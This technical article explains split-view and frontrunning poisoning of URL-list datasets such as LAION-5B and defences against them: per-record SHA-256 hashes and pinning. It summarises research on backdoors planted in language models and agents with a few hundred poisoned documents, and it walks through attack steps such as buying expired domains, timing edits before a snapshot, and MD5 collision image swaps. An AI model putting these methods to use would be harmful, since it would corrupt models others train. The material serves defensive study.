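# Hashing and pinning web-scale training datasets against split-view poisoning

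## URL lists, snapshots and the moments at which content can change

A web-scale training dataset is a collection of text or images from the public web, often from millions of sites, used to train machine-learning models. The largest image datasets cover billions of pictures. Most people who train on one receive a list of web addresses from the organisation that assembled it and download the pictures themselves, sometimes years after the organisation last did so. Whoever controls an address by then decides what they get. Hashing and pinning are two defences against this. In hashing, the publisher records a short fingerprint of every file so that users can tell whether it has changed. In pinning, users tie a training run to one exact version of the data.

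### Lists of addresses and stored copies

The non-profit research organisation LAION released LAION-5B, a URL-list dataset, in March 2022. The publisher of a URL-list dataset provides web addresses (URLs) with captions or labels, and each user downloads the content from the live web. Each of LAION-5B's 5.85 billion rows holds an image's URL, a caption and a few numbers such as the image's width and height.

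Beaumont (2022) describes how LAION built the list in *LAION-5B*, the release announcement. LAION started with pages from Common Crawl, a non-profit that copies billions of web pages and gives the copies away. It searched them for image links with alternative text, the short description that a website's author can attach to a picture. It then downloaded the pictures, scored them with CLIP, a model that measures how well a picture fits a text, and dropped the roughly 90% of candidates that scored too low. LAION therefore paired captions from a stored copy of the web with pictures from the live web. LAION's FAQ page, *Questions, answered*, calls the datasets "simply indexes to the internet". LAION discarded the photos after scoring them, so anyone who wants them has to download them again.

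Storage is one reason to publish a list of URLs instead of the images. *LAION-400-MILLION OPEN DATASET* (Schuhmann, 2021) gives 50 gigabytes as the size of the addresses and captions for LAION-400M, which has about 400 million images. The images take 10 terabytes, two hundred times as much, even after LAION shrank them to 256 by 256 pixels. The datasheet in *LAION-5B*, the research paper on a later and larger dataset, gives size as the reason for not offering an archive.

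Copyright and privacy are also reasons to distribute URLs instead of images. LAION licenses its list freely, but the images belong to other people, and Schuhmann notes that the 10-terabyte version is for internal use "due to licensing issues". The datasheet advises people who find a sensitive picture of themselves to have the hosting website delete it, because later users of the list will then no longer receive it. This also helps attackers, since anyone who can remove a picture from all future downloads can also replace it.

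Unlike a URL list, a snapshot is a stored copy of content as it stood at one time, and every user gets the same copy. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Wikimedia Downloads* page offers complete copies, known as dumps, of Wikipedia and its sister sites. The foundation published these twice a month until January 2026, when it moved to a monthly schedule (*Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps*, 2026).

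Common Crawl's releases are snapshots too. *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Paris, Nagel and colleagues, 2026) announces one with 2.14 billion pages, which take up about 85 tebibytes compressed (a tebibyte is roughly 1.1 terabytes). The images behind LAION-5B would fill several hundred terabytes, which a well-funded host could still store. Copyright and privacy are probably more lasting obstacles than storage, because cheaper disks would not remove them.

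Two people who download LAION-5B a year apart may train on different pictures, whereas two people who download the same Wikipedia dump a year apart train on the same text.

### The parties

- The publisher collects the dataset and issues the list or the snapshot. Security papers also use the words "maintainer" and "curator".
- The website owner hosts the file behind an address, has made no promise to keep it there, and may not know that a dataset lists it.
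- The downloader tool is the program that visits every address and saves what comes back. LAION recommends one called img2dataset. Beaumont reports that it fetches 100 million images in 20 hours on a single machine, a speed at which nobody inspects the files as they arrive.
- The user runs the tool and trains a model on the result.
- The attacker wants to influence that model, and tries to do it through the websites that the dataset draws on.

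### Data poisoning

Data poisoning means putting chosen examples into a training set so that the model learns something the attacker wants. Large models cope well with random errors such as wrong captions. Poisoned examples do more harm because they all push the model in the same direction.

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023; IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, 2024) is the main study of how an attacker could get such examples into a real dataset. In one experiment, the researchers chose a label, such as "apple", and found 1,000 images in LAION-400M, about 0.00025% of the dataset, that had the word in their captions and sat on web domains anyone could buy. In their own copy of the dataset, they replaced all 1,000 with one unrelated picture. They did the same for nine other labels and trained a CLIP model on the result. The model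 then assigned the attacker's label to the unrelated picture for 60% of the targets.

Other attacks plant a backdoor, a hidden pattern that changes the model's behaviour only when it appears in the input. Hundreds of earlier papers had studied poisoning, but they generally assumed that the attacker could already modify the training data.

### Content hashes

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a value of fixed length. SHA-256, a widely used one, produces 256 bits, which people usually write as 64 characters. The same bytes always give the same value. If even one byte changes, the new value bears no visible relation to the old one. Here are the SHA-256 values of two five-byte files, one containing the word "hello" and the other "Hello":

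```
hello  2cf24dba5fb0a30e26e83b2ac5b9e29e1b161e5c1fa7425e73043362938b9824
Hello  185f8db32271fe25f561a6fc938b2e264306ec304eda518007d1764826381969
```

A content hash is a value computed from a file's exact bytes. A publisher can put one beside each URL in the list, and the user can compare it with the hash of the file they download. If the hashes match, the user has, for practical purposes, the same file that the publisher hashed. A mismatch shows only that the bytes differ, which can happen because an attacker replaced the file or because the website saved an image again at a lower quality.

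The comparison is worth something only if nobody can make a different file with the same hash. Cryptographers distinguish two forms of this requirement:

- Second-preimage resistance: given a particular file, nobody can find a different file with the same hash.
- Collision resistance: nobody can find any two different files with the same hash, even when free to choose both.

Collision resistance is the stronger property because an attacker who can choose both files has a much easier search. Similarly, you would need 253 other people for an even chance that one of them shares your birthday, but only 23 people for an even chance that two of them share a birthday. With SHA-256, trial and error would take about 2^256 attempts to match a given file and about 2^128 to find a colliding pair, and neither is feasible.

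Which property of the hash function matters depends on who made the original file. If someone else made the image and the publisher has already hashed it, an attacker needs a second preimage to swap it unnoticed. An attacker who supplied the image needs only a collision, which is easier to find. They can prepare a harmless image and a malicious one with the same hash, let the publisher collect the harmless one, and swap them later.

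### Four moments on one timeline

For every item in a dataset, the publisher first collects the content, then hashes it or stores a snapshot, and the user later downloads it. An attacker can change the content between any two of these steps.

```
            publisher          publisher takes            user
            collects          hash or snapshot          downloads
----------------c---------------------h---------------------d--------> time
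 change before       change before         change before
  collection            hashing              download
```

Each item has its own timeline. Common Crawl's August 2026 crawl ran from 7 to 20 August, so it copied some pages almost two weeks after others.

In split-view poisoning, an attacker changes the content behind a listed URL at time *a*, after the publisher saw it at time *c* and before a user downloads it at time *d*, so *c* < *a* < *d*. This is possible because the published list fixes the URLs but not the content they lead to. The name refers to the publisher and the user seeing different content at the same URL.

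Carlini and colleagues studied attacks that use expired domains. When the owner of a domain name stops paying for it, anyone can register it and serve any file at the old addresses. They found that an attacker could control at least 0.01% of each dataset they studied for less than $60 a year. The attacker does not need to know when anyone will download the dataset, because they control what those addresses serve for as long as they hold the domain.

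Frontrunning poisoning suits an attacker who can change a source only briefly. Anyone can vandalise a Wikipedia article, but editors often undo the damage within minutes. The time they take to notice and undo a malicious change is the detection time, Δ. An edit made at a random moment will probably be undone before the next snapshot. But Carlini and colleagues found that the program that made the snapshots processed articles in a predictable order, and they could estimate when it would reach a given article, usually to within about half an hour.

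An attacker who edits just before that moment gets the malicious text into the snapshot, which the editors' later repair does not change. A slide in Carlini's talk *Poisoning web-scale training datasets is practical* reads, "Snapshots turn temporary vandalism into a permanent part of the record". In the diagram's terms, the attacker's edit falls within *h* − Δ ≤ *a* ≤ *h*. For a snapshot, *c* and *h* are effectively one moment, because the publisher stores what it fetches.

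For a URL list, *c* and *h* can be far apart. LAION-5B was released in March 2022 without image hashes. In its announcement of a revised version, LAION (2024) dates the hashes to early 2023, after the poisoning study. The table shows what happens when a user of a URL list compares hashes and the attacker's change is still in place at download.

| When the attacker changes the file | File the publisher hashes | Result of the user's comparison |
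|---|---|---|
| Before collection | The malicious one | Match |
| Between collection and hashing | The harmless one, if the publisher kept its first copy; the malicious one, if it downloads the file again | Mismatch if the publisher kept its copy; match if not |
| Between hashing and download | The harmless one | Mismatch |

The hash function correctly produces a match in the top row, because a hash only identifies a file and does not show whether the file was safe to begin with.

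### What the attacker can and cannot do

A defence makes sense only in relation to a threat model, which is a description of what an attacker can do. Carlini and colleagues assume an attacker with little money and no special skill. The attacker can change the content at a small number of addresses, and knows which addresses the dataset uses because the publisher has made the list public. The attacker cannot add or remove addresses or edit the captions, so the "apple" experiment began with a search for captions that already contained the word.

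In this model, the publisher, the downloader's developers and the user are all honest, so it does not cover an insider or someone who breaks into the publisher's account and rewrites the list. Either could replace the hashes too, so users also need a way to check that the list itself is genuine.

Carlini and colleagues also set aside several other ways to change a file, such as breaking into a website or tampering with an unencrypted connection. Those would only make the attacks easier. The attacker's method makes little difference to a user who compares hashes, since the comparison catches any change made after hashing.

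The attacks depend mainly on two more assumptions. Split-view poisoning works only if users do not compare what they download with what the publisher saw, and frontrunning works only if the publisher takes some time to notice a malicious change.

The conference's reviewers objected to the assumption about users. They said the attack worked only where standard integrity protection was missing, so it exposed no new flaw in established security. The researchers agreed that the attack required this protection to be missing, but replied that every large-scale dataset of the previous decade lacked it. Three more datasets had been released without hashes since they first posted the paper.

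## How much of a URL-list dataset an attacker can take over

The exposure of a URL-list dataset depends on how many items an attacker could control compared with how many are needed to change a model trained on it. Carlini and colleagues counted the items an attacker could control in 2022 and 2023, and nobody appears to have repeated their count since. Estimates of the number needed have changed more. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 show that a few hundred samples are enough for some attacks, while others need hundreds of thousands.

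### Expired and buyable domains

Carlini and colleagues searched the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory of domain names, for every domain in each dataset. They did this from two distant data centres in May 2022 and again in August 2022, and counted a domain as expired only if all four lookups found no record. This made it less likely that a temporary fault would inflate the figures.

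The researchers counted an expired domain as buyable if at least one registrar, a company that sells domain names, offered it for sale in August 2022. They excluded domains held by squatters, who register names to resell them, because buying from a squatter is often slow and expensive. They then ranked the buyable domains by the number of dataset images per dollar and calculated how much of the dataset an attacker could control by spending $1,000.

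The table gives their results for four datasets. FaceScrub contains pictures of celebrities' faces. COYO-700M contains captioned images, as LAION-400M does, and OBELISC contains web pages with their images. The last column is the buyable share multiplied by the size of the dataset.

| Dataset | Released | Images | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 | Buyable images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
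| FaceScrub | 2014 | 100,000 | 4.51% | at least 0.61% | about 610 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | at least 0.05% | about 204,000 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | at least 0.10% | about 747,000 |
| OBELISC | 2023 | 353 million | 0.09% | at least 0.01% | about 35,000 |

Although FaceScrub has by far the largest buyable share, it has by far the fewest buyable images. Which figure matters more depends on how many images an attack needs.

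A smaller budget buys more images per dollar, because an attacker can take the cheapest ones first. At July 2023 prices, $60 a year was enough to control 0.01% of LAION-400M, about 40,800 images, at roughly 0.15 cents each. Spending $1,000 raises the average to about half a cent per image.

These shares are best read as a minimum. An expired domain that someone has re-registered has a DNS record again, so the lookups don't distinguish it from a healthy site. The count therefore misses any domains that an attacker had already taken. It also leaves out websites that someone could break into and images that site owners might change themselves.

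An auditor can repeat the DNS part of the measurement without buying anything. The result needs a date, since more domains lapse every month and some owners renew late.

### Why a new list is already exposed

Kakao Brain, a Korean AI company, released COYO-700M on 30 August 2022, while Carlini and colleagues were writing their paper. They measured it the same day and found that 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that an attacker could have bought for less than $1,000 in total.

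This happened because the publisher took nearly a year to collect the dataset, and some of the domains it visited first expired before it finished. A publisher that checks each address only once, when collecting it, therefore releases a list that is partly out of date.

Older lists generally have a larger share of their images on expired domains, because the domains have had longer to lapse. The share was 6.48% for PubFig, a face dataset from 2010, and 3.70% for VGG Face, from 2015. But COYO-700M had a larger expired share on release than the 1.04% of Conceptual Captions 3M (CC-3M), a captioned-image dataset four years older, so age is only a rough guide. The kinds of website on a list presumably matter too, since a large photo-sharing service is less likely to let its domain lapse than a small shop.

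### Evidence since 2023

More recent work on URL lists counts failed downloads instead of expired domains. *Embedding Geometries of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training* (2024) reports that fewer than 90% of the images sought from DataComp, another large list of captioned images, could be downloaded. A later DataComp crawl, described in *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026), had tried 371.8 million addresses by 3 April 2026 and received a file from 76.1% of them. The two projects used different parts of DataComp and different software, so the gap between their figures does not measure how fast links decay.

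Neither figure measures the share of the dataset an attacker could take over. A download can fail because the domain's owner deleted one picture or because the server blocks automated visitors, but in both cases the owner still holds the domain. A domain that an attacker has bought returns a valid image, so it counts as a successful download.

People still rebuild datasets from URL lists. *Theia* (2026) describes a project that needed 100,000 images from Incidents1M, a dataset of disaster and accident photographs whose publisher provides only labels and URLs. Dead links and bot protection hindered the download, so whenever a URL failed, the downloader tried another from the remaining 1.7 million. It also checked that each file was complete, to exclude partial downloads and error pages saved as images. An intact image served by a domain's new owner would presumably pass that check.

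Recent evidence from software distribution shows that people often re-register expired domains that other people's software still relies on. Maven Central, a repository of Java packages, organises them under names based on internet domains. *Zombies in Alternate Realities* (2026) examines what happens to those names after a domain expires or changes hands. In 547 cases someone published new package versions afterwards, and in 290 of these someone had since re-registered the domain. These findings do not concern training data, and they do not show that any of the new holders were malicious.

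### Counting the downloads an attacker could have reached

An attacker who takes over an expired domain in an old URL list reaches only the people who download the dataset afterwards. Carlini and colleagues therefore measured how often people still downloaded such datasets.

For each of their ten original datasets, they bought six expired domains: the three that had hosted the most images and three chosen at random. They put no images on these domains, so a request for a picture received the standard "not found" error. Downloaders noticed nothing unusual, and nobody's training data changed. The server recorded the time and URL of each request, along with a hash of the visitor's IP address.

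About 15 million requests arrived every month. Around 77% of the traffic carried the browser identification built into img2dataset, but web crawlers and other internet users visited the domains too. To separate out the real downloads, the researchers counted an IP address as downloading a dataset only if it met two conditions within a period of time:

- Recall: it requested at least 90% of the dataset's URLs on the researchers' domains, including at least one from each of the six.
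- Precision: at least half of its requests to those domains were for URLs in the dataset.

A general web crawler fails the precision test because it also requests other pages, and a casual visitor fails the recall test. For CC-3M, the server received requests from 2,401 IP addresses in a month. Of these, 2,007 passed the precision test, 70 passed the recall test, and 64 passed both.

The order of the requests supports the count. The list for Conceptual 12M, a larger relative of CC-3M, is in random order, and most of these visitors went through it from top to bottom, some in a few hours and others over several weeks. Someone without the list would be unlikely to request unrelated pictures in that sequence.

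The researchers found more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. The paper gives the monitoring period as twelve months in one place and six in another. The monthly minimums in its results add up to 82 downloads, which fits the longer period better. LAION-400M had at least 10 downloads a month, and PubFig, by then twelve years old, had at least 15.

The true number is probably higher. Anyone who spread a download over several IP addresses or downloaded only part of a dataset could fail the recall test. Partial downloads are common for the billion-image lists because people publish smaller selections from them, such as LAION-Aesthetics.

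One download can also affect many people. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), an audit of a web-scraped dataset, notes that the makers of the image generators Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and Imagen all disclosed training on subsets of LAION-5B. A download count measures how many chances an attacker has, but it is a poor guide to how many people would use the resulting models.

### The search for real attacks

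Expired domains had been available for years, so someone might already have used them for poisoning. Carlini and colleagues looked for domains whose owner and images had both changed since the dataset's release, because either change alone is common and usually innocent.

The researchers began with CC-3M because they had the original image files, and examined every domain that hosted more than ten of them. They found one candidate by comparing the images by appearance. A squatter had bought the domain, and it returned an advertisement in place of every image. A stricter comparison with cryptographic hashes turned up two more candidates, but both domains still belonged to their original owners. The domains' DNS records had lapsed for a while, and the sites had re-encoded their images.

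LAION-400M was harder to search because nobody had saved the original files, so the researchers had to compare CLIP's numerical summaries of the images. By this measure, 183 million of the 408 million images had changed between November 2021 and August 2022, across 4.2 million of the dataset's 5.6 million domains. The researchers inspected a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most changed images. Many still had the same owner, some were for sale, and none looked malicious.

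The CC-3M result is fairly strong for the larger domains, where the researchers could compare every file with the original. The LAION-400M result is much weaker, because they inspected only about one in a thousand of the domains with changes. An attacker who replaced a few hundred images on a handful of small sites could easily have gone unnoticed. Both searches ended before the paper made the method widely known.

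### What 1,000 replaced images did

Controlling some of the images matters only if it is enough to change a model. In the CLIP experiment described earlier, Carlini and colleagues tried ten labels. For six of them, 1,000 copies of one picture were enough to make the model give that picture the attacker's label.

In the same training run, the researchers also tried to make the safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion reject harmless pictures. The filter uses CLIP to compare a picture with a list of sexual concepts and blocks it if the match is too close. The researchers chose ten harmless pictures. For each, they found 1,000 captions that LAION's metadata marked as unsafe and replaced the images for those captions with the harmless picture. The filter then blocked about 90% of the ten pictures.

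For each of the two goals, all the replaced images came from domains that an attacker could have bought for less than $1,000 in total.

One thousand images out of 408 million is about 0.00025%. (The paper's appendix mistakenly prints 0.000025%, which would be about 100 images.) For $60, an attacker could buy control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or 40,800 images, about 40 times as many as one target needed. The attacker could not use all of them for one target, because only images with a suitable caption would help, and a rare label might not have 1,000 of those on cheap domains.

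The success rates show only that an attacker can attach a wrong label to one chosen image, because the researchers tested the model on the same picture they had inserted 1,000 times. The model might not mislabel other pictures of the same thing. The researchers also tried only one number of replacements on one size of dataset, so it is unclear whether 200 replacements would have worked or whether LAION-5B would need more than 1,000.

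### How few samples suffice

Souly, Rando and colleagues later trained 72 language models from scratch to test directly how the number of samples an attacker needs changes with the size of the dataset (*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, 2025). The work was a collaboration between the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

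The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The researchers followed the usual practice of training larger models on more text, so the largest model got more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set, intending to create a simple backdoor that makes the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents and did not work with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model, a share more than 20 times smaller.

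The researchers also trained an existing model to switch from English to German after a trigger. At poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%, the attack's success again followed the number of poisoned samples the model had seen. The same was true in fine-tuning, the later and smaller round of training that turns a raw model into an assistant, when they increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

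Most earlier studies assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data. Anthropic calls this unrealistic in its account of the study, because even a small percentage of a large model's training data would be more poisoned text than would probably ever exist. This assumption can make large models look safer than they are.

### What a near-constant count does to a percentage

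Suppose that an attack needs *K* poisoned items, that the dataset has *N* items and that an attacker can control a share *f* of them. The attack is within reach when

*f* × *N* ≥ *K*.

If *K*, the number of poisoned items an attack needs, grows in proportion to the dataset size *N*, the attacker needs the same percentage of the dataset whatever its size. If *K* stays constant, the share needed is *K*/*N*, which shrinks as the dataset grows. A publisher who tolerates 0.01% then accepts 100 poisoned items in a dataset of a million, 40,800 in LAION-400M and 585,000 in LAION-5B.

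If *K* is 1,000 images, as in the CLIP experiment, cutting the buyable share of LAION-400M a hundredfold, from 0.05% to 0.0005%, would still leave about 2,000 images within reach, which is more than *K*. The same budget buys only about 610 images in FaceScrub, even though its buyable share is far larger. This does not make FaceScrub safe, because a model trained on 100,000 faces may well need fewer than 1,000 poisoned ones. Nobody has shown that the number of poisoned images needed stays constant across dataset sizes for image models like CLIP, so applying a constant *K* to these datasets is an extrapolation from text.

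The 250 documents also have to reach the training set, which is harder for an attacker who does not know what a publisher will collect. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the odds for comments posted on public web pages. They simulated the process on stored pages, without posting anything on real sites:

- 3.4% of pages had comments.
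- Text extraction kept 71.9% of the comments they inserted.
- 5.5% of what remained passed the filters that publishers use to remove poor text.

Multiplying these gives about 0.13%. To get 250 poisoned pages into the final dataset, an attacker would have to try between 100,000 and a million pages.

Split-view poisoning avoids most of this loss. The publisher has already chosen the addresses and filtered the original files, so a replacement only has to pass the checks in the user's downloader. In the 2026 DataComp crawl, downloaded images were most often rejected for being too small, which an attacker can easily avoid.

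### Harms that need more than a few hundred samples

The figure of 250 is for a simple behaviour. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive the fine-tuning that turns a raw model into a product. Further training on clean text weakened the language-switching backdoor.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more difficult attack. They trained models of up to 4 billion parameters to operate a computer by typing commands, and poisoned only the text used in the first stage of training to see whether the finished system would run an attacker's command. They sampled 32 answers to each test prompt and counted a success if any answer contained the command.

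With 250 poisoned documents, the success rate was 0% at every model size tested. With 2,500, it reached 1.4% on the largest model. When poisoned documents made up 0.1% of the training text, or about 500,000 documents, the rate was 92.7% for a trigger that occurs naturally in users' requests and 10.5% for a rare string that an attacker has to insert.

The experiment shows that 250 documents is not a universal threshold, but it does not settle whether the number needed is constant for this behaviour. With the rare string, 50,000 documents gave success rates of 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% for the small, medium and large models. Each figure comes from a single training run, and repeated runs at the 0.1% rate varied widely.

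Model size does not have a consistent effect either. With the poisoned share fixed at 0.1%, Hu and colleagues found that larger models were easier to attack. Graf and colleagues, who used poisoned comments to make models favour one company over another, found that fine-tuning removed more of the effect in larger models. In their largest model (1.3 billion parameters), the same share shifted preference by 19 percentage points before fine-tuning and 2.6 points after. The two teams planted different behaviours and fine-tuned their models differently, and either difference could explain the disagreement.

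Percentages remain the right measure for an attacker who wants to make a model worse in general. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained language models with different shares of corrupted text and measured how much worse they became at predicting clean text. The relative increase in perplexity, a standard measure of prediction error, approximately followed

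Δ ≈ *C* ε^*a*,

where ε is the poisoned share and *C* and *a* are constants fitted to the results. Both constants changed with the size of the model and the length of training, so the formula does not give one safe percentage for every model. But the damage depends on the share, and a few hundred bad documents in a corpus of billions would have almost no effect on overall quality.

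## Making the hash list: what to hash, when, and with which function

A few hundred replaced images can be enough for an attack, so a publisher has to hash every item in the dataset. If an attacker replaced 1,000 images in LAION-400M, a hash list covering a random 1% of the dataset would expose about 10 of them and leave the rest in the training set.

Even a complete hash list can fail if the publisher hashed the wrong bytes, hashed the files after an attacker had changed them, or chose a hash function that an attacker can defeat.

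### Hash the file as the website sent it

Carlini and colleagues recommend hashing each file exactly as it arrives from the website, because downloaders usually alter it right afterwards. By default, *img2dataset*, the downloader that LAION recommends, shrinks each picture to fit a 256-by-256-pixel square, fills the remaining space with white borders and saves the result as a JPEG, according to its documentation (Beaumont, 2021). Users can choose another size, crop the picture instead, or save it in a different format.

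*DATACOMP* (Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023) describes CommonPool, a URL-list dataset of 12.8 billion captioned images from which the smaller DataComp datasets are drawn. CommonPool's download software also blurs every face it detects.

Two users with different processing settings therefore end up with different files, even if the website sent them the same picture. A hash of the processed file would be useful only to people who had copied the publisher's settings exactly. The only version all users share is the file as it arrived.

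*img2dataset* hashes that file before processing it and stores the hash in the metadata, using SHA-256 by default. A publisher who collects images with the tool already has the right hashes and only needs to keep that column. Hashing adds little computation. Beaumont estimates that a thousand average images a second amount to about 130 megabytes, and that resizing several thousand a second can occupy 16 processor cores. A single modern core can usually hash several hundred megabytes a second.

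The file must also be complete before its hash goes on the list. The downloader in *Theia* writes each image to a temporary file in 64-kilobyte pieces and renames it only after the last piece has arrived. A publisher can pass the same pieces to the hash function as they arrive and discard the hash if the download fails. Otherwise the list may contain the hash of only part of an image, and everyone who later downloads the whole image will see a mismatch.

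### Hashes that cover only the address and caption

A column named "hash" does not necessarily protect the images. LAION-5B had such a column in 2022, but LAION had computed the hashes from each image's URL and caption. LAION published its watermark and safety scores in separate tables, and users needed the hashes to match each score to the right row. If someone buys a listed domain and replaces the images, the URLs and captions stay the same, so these hashes do not change.

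Each row in CommonPool has both an identifier computed from the URL and caption and a separate SHA-256 hash of the image. Gadre and colleagues used the identifier to remove repeated rows, but note that it would not catch the same image at two URLs, because it is not computed from the image.

A publisher should state in the dataset's description what each hash covers. In *hash in the metadata*, qqlu1992 (2023), a user of LAION's high-resolution subset, asked in July 2023 how to check the hash in its metadata, and the thread shows no reply. Without a description, a user can download some images, hash the raw files and see whether any of the results appear in the hash column. The user should try several images, because websites often change them for innocent reasons.

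### Keep the address, caption and hash in one record

An image hash protects a training example only if it is tied to a particular address and caption. Suppose a publisher releases the hashes as one large set, and users accept any file whose hash is in the set. An attacker who controls 1,000 addresses with "apple" in their captions could serve a picture of a pear from elsewhere in the dataset at all of them. Every copy would pass the check, and the model would learn from 1,000 examples of a pear labelled as an apple.

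If the hash is in the same record as the URL and caption, the user compares each file only with the hash for its address, and the pear fails the check. Carlini and colleagues propose, for a different purpose, that publishers let the public check the whole set of URLs, captions and hashes. This would stop a compromised publisher from giving different users different versions and help people find wrong captions and expired addresses.

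For example, one record in *laion samples*, a small extract of LAION data on Hugging Face, holds the address of a book cover on Amazon's servers, the book's title as the caption, and a 32-character MD5 hash. Putting the hashes in a separate file and matching them by row order is riskier than keeping each hash in its image's record. If someone removes one row from the main list, every later hash is matched to the wrong image.

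A more useful record would also give the file's length and the time of the download:

```
url         the address requested
caption     the text exactly as collected
sha256      hash of the file received, before any processing
length      number of bytes in that file
fetched     date and time of the download
```

The time matters because a hash offers no protection against changes made before it was computed.

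### Hash the same download that was inspected

Publishers usually inspect images with software before listing them, for example to remove explicit pictures or pictures that do not fit their captions. They should hash the same download that they inspected. If they download the file again to hash it, the website may have changed owners in the meantime, and the list could then include the hash of a picture that was never inspected.

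For LAION-5B, this gap reached about a year, going by the release date. According to *LAION-5B*, after 5.85 billion images had passed its caption check, LAION downloaded them again to compute the safety and watermark scores, and it released the list on 31 March 2022. LAION dates the image hashes to March 2023. It also says that the dataset draws on Common Crawl data up to September 2022, which cannot be right for a list released in March 2022.

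An attacker could have replaced many images during that year. In 2022, Carlini and colleagues measured the share of images on expired domains in each of the dataset's three parts, and their figures add up to about 24 million images. An attacker who spent $1,000 per part on these domains could have controlled more than 900,000 images.

Whether this gap matters depends on where LAION got the files it hashed. If it used copies or records from its earlier downloads, an image replaced during the gap will fail the hash check. If it downloaded the images again in 2023, the list contains the replacement's hash, and the replacement will pass.

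LAION's description gives the date and purpose of the hashes but not the source of the files. It says the hashes cover "all the original LAION-5B images", which a new download could not have done because many of the websites no longer existed. This favours the first explanation. But the second download in 2022 shrank the images, and a smaller copy can't be used to compute the original file's hash, so LAION would have needed either the full-size files or hashes that the downloader had recorded at the time. Because the source is still unclear, a careful user should assume that the hashes protect only against changes made after March 2023.

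The problem is clearer for LAION-400M. Nobody saved its original files, yet Carlini and colleagues report that LAION now publishes SHA-256 hashes for it. Unless someone recorded those hashes in 2021, they must come from a later download. Judging by CLIP, 175 million of the 408 million images differed from the originals by April 2022, five months after the release. Four months later the figure had risen only to 183 million, so most of the difference may come from how the researchers processed the images rather than from changes on the websites. Even so, hashes taken in 2022 would have certified every image among those 175 million that had really changed.

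CommonPool has a much smaller gap. Gadre and colleagues downloaded the images between December 2022 and March 2023 and filtered those same copies. Removing explicit material reduced the set from about 16.8 billion images to 13.6 billion, and removing near-copies of test images reduced it to 13.1 billion. They used *img2dataset*, which hashes each file on arrival, so the hashes very probably come from the files they filtered.

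CommonPool's captions, however, came from Common Crawl's copies of web pages, some from 2014. If a domain changed hands between 2014 and the download, CommonPool could contain the old owner's caption paired with the new owner's picture, along with a correct hash of that picture. A publisher can reduce this risk by starting from recent crawls and downloading the images soon afterwards.

### Adding hashes to an older dataset

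Many lists have no image hashes, and their publishers no longer have the files. For an old list, the oldest surviving copy is a better source of hashes than a new download, because hashing a new download would treat every change since the release as part of the original.

Carlini and colleagues note that a trusted third party can supply the hashes instead of the publisher, provided that its copy of the data is older than any attack. They had the CC-3M images as downloaded in 2018, and they keep a public backup of hashes for datasets whose original or nearly original files they have.

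Old metadata may also help, since *img2dataset* records the hash of the raw file even when it keeps only a small version of the image. A publisher could ask early users for these records. If two people downloaded the dataset independently and their hashes for an image agree, any change to that image must predate both downloads. The publisher should then label each hash with its download date, because one list may combine hashes from several downloads.

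### MD5, SHA-1 or SHA-256

Three hash functions appear in descriptions of these datasets: MD5 (128-bit output), SHA-1 (160-bit) and SHA-256 (256-bit). Cryptographers consider MD5 and SHA-1 broken, but the known attacks on them help only some potential poisoners.

MD5 still protects against someone who buys an expired domain after the publisher has hashed its images. This attacker needs a second preimage, which is a different file with the same hash as the original. The best published attack on MD5 that could find one, by Yu Sasaki and Kazumaro Aoki in 2009, takes about 2^123 steps. That is only slightly better than trying 2^128 files at random, and both are impossible in practice.

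Someone who supplied the original file needs only a collision, and an ordinary laptop can find two files with the same MD5 hash in seconds. With a little more work the two files can be valid images that show different pictures:

1. The attacker computes two short file openings that differ in a few bytes but leave MD5 in the same internal state.
2. The attacker adds the same ending to both. MD5 reads a file from start to finish, so after identical endings the two hashes are still equal.
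3. The ending contains a harmless picture followed by a malicious one. The bytes that differ set the length of a comment, a part of the file that image viewers skip. In one file the comment is short, and the viewer shows the harmless picture. In the other the comment covers the harmless picture, and the viewer shows the malicious one.

Once a publisher has collected and hashed the harmless version, the attacker can swap the files without causing a mismatch.

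Marc Stevens and colleagues produced the first SHA-1 collision in 2017. In 2020, Gaëtan Leurent and Thomas Peyrin estimated that a collision would cost about $11,000 in rented computing. They put the cost at about $45,000 for a more flexible kind, in which the attacker can choose a different beginning for each of the two colliding files. The table compares the work each attacker would face.

| | Buys the domain after hashing | Supplied the file before hashing |
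|---|---|---|
| What the attacker needs | A second preimage | A collision |
| MD5 | About 2^123 steps | Seconds on a laptop |
| SHA-1 | About 2^160 steps | About $11,000 at 2020 prices |
| SHA-256 | About 2^256 steps | About 2^128 steps |

An attacker who supplied the file could have made it malicious from the start, and no hash function would have prevented that. A collision helps the attacker when the publisher's filters would have rejected the malicious picture. It also leaves a harmless file in the publisher's archive, so an auditor would find nothing wrong there.

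If a list already uses MD5, its hashes are still worth checking. They protect against the attack Carlini and colleagues studied, in which someone buys expired domains and changes the content served from them. For a new list, there is no good reason to accept MD5's weakness. A publisher may want MD5 hashes as well, because the child-protection organisations that worked with LAION share MD5 hashes of known illegal images. The record can then hold both MD5 and SHA-256 hashes, and users should check the SHA-256.

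### Which function LAION used

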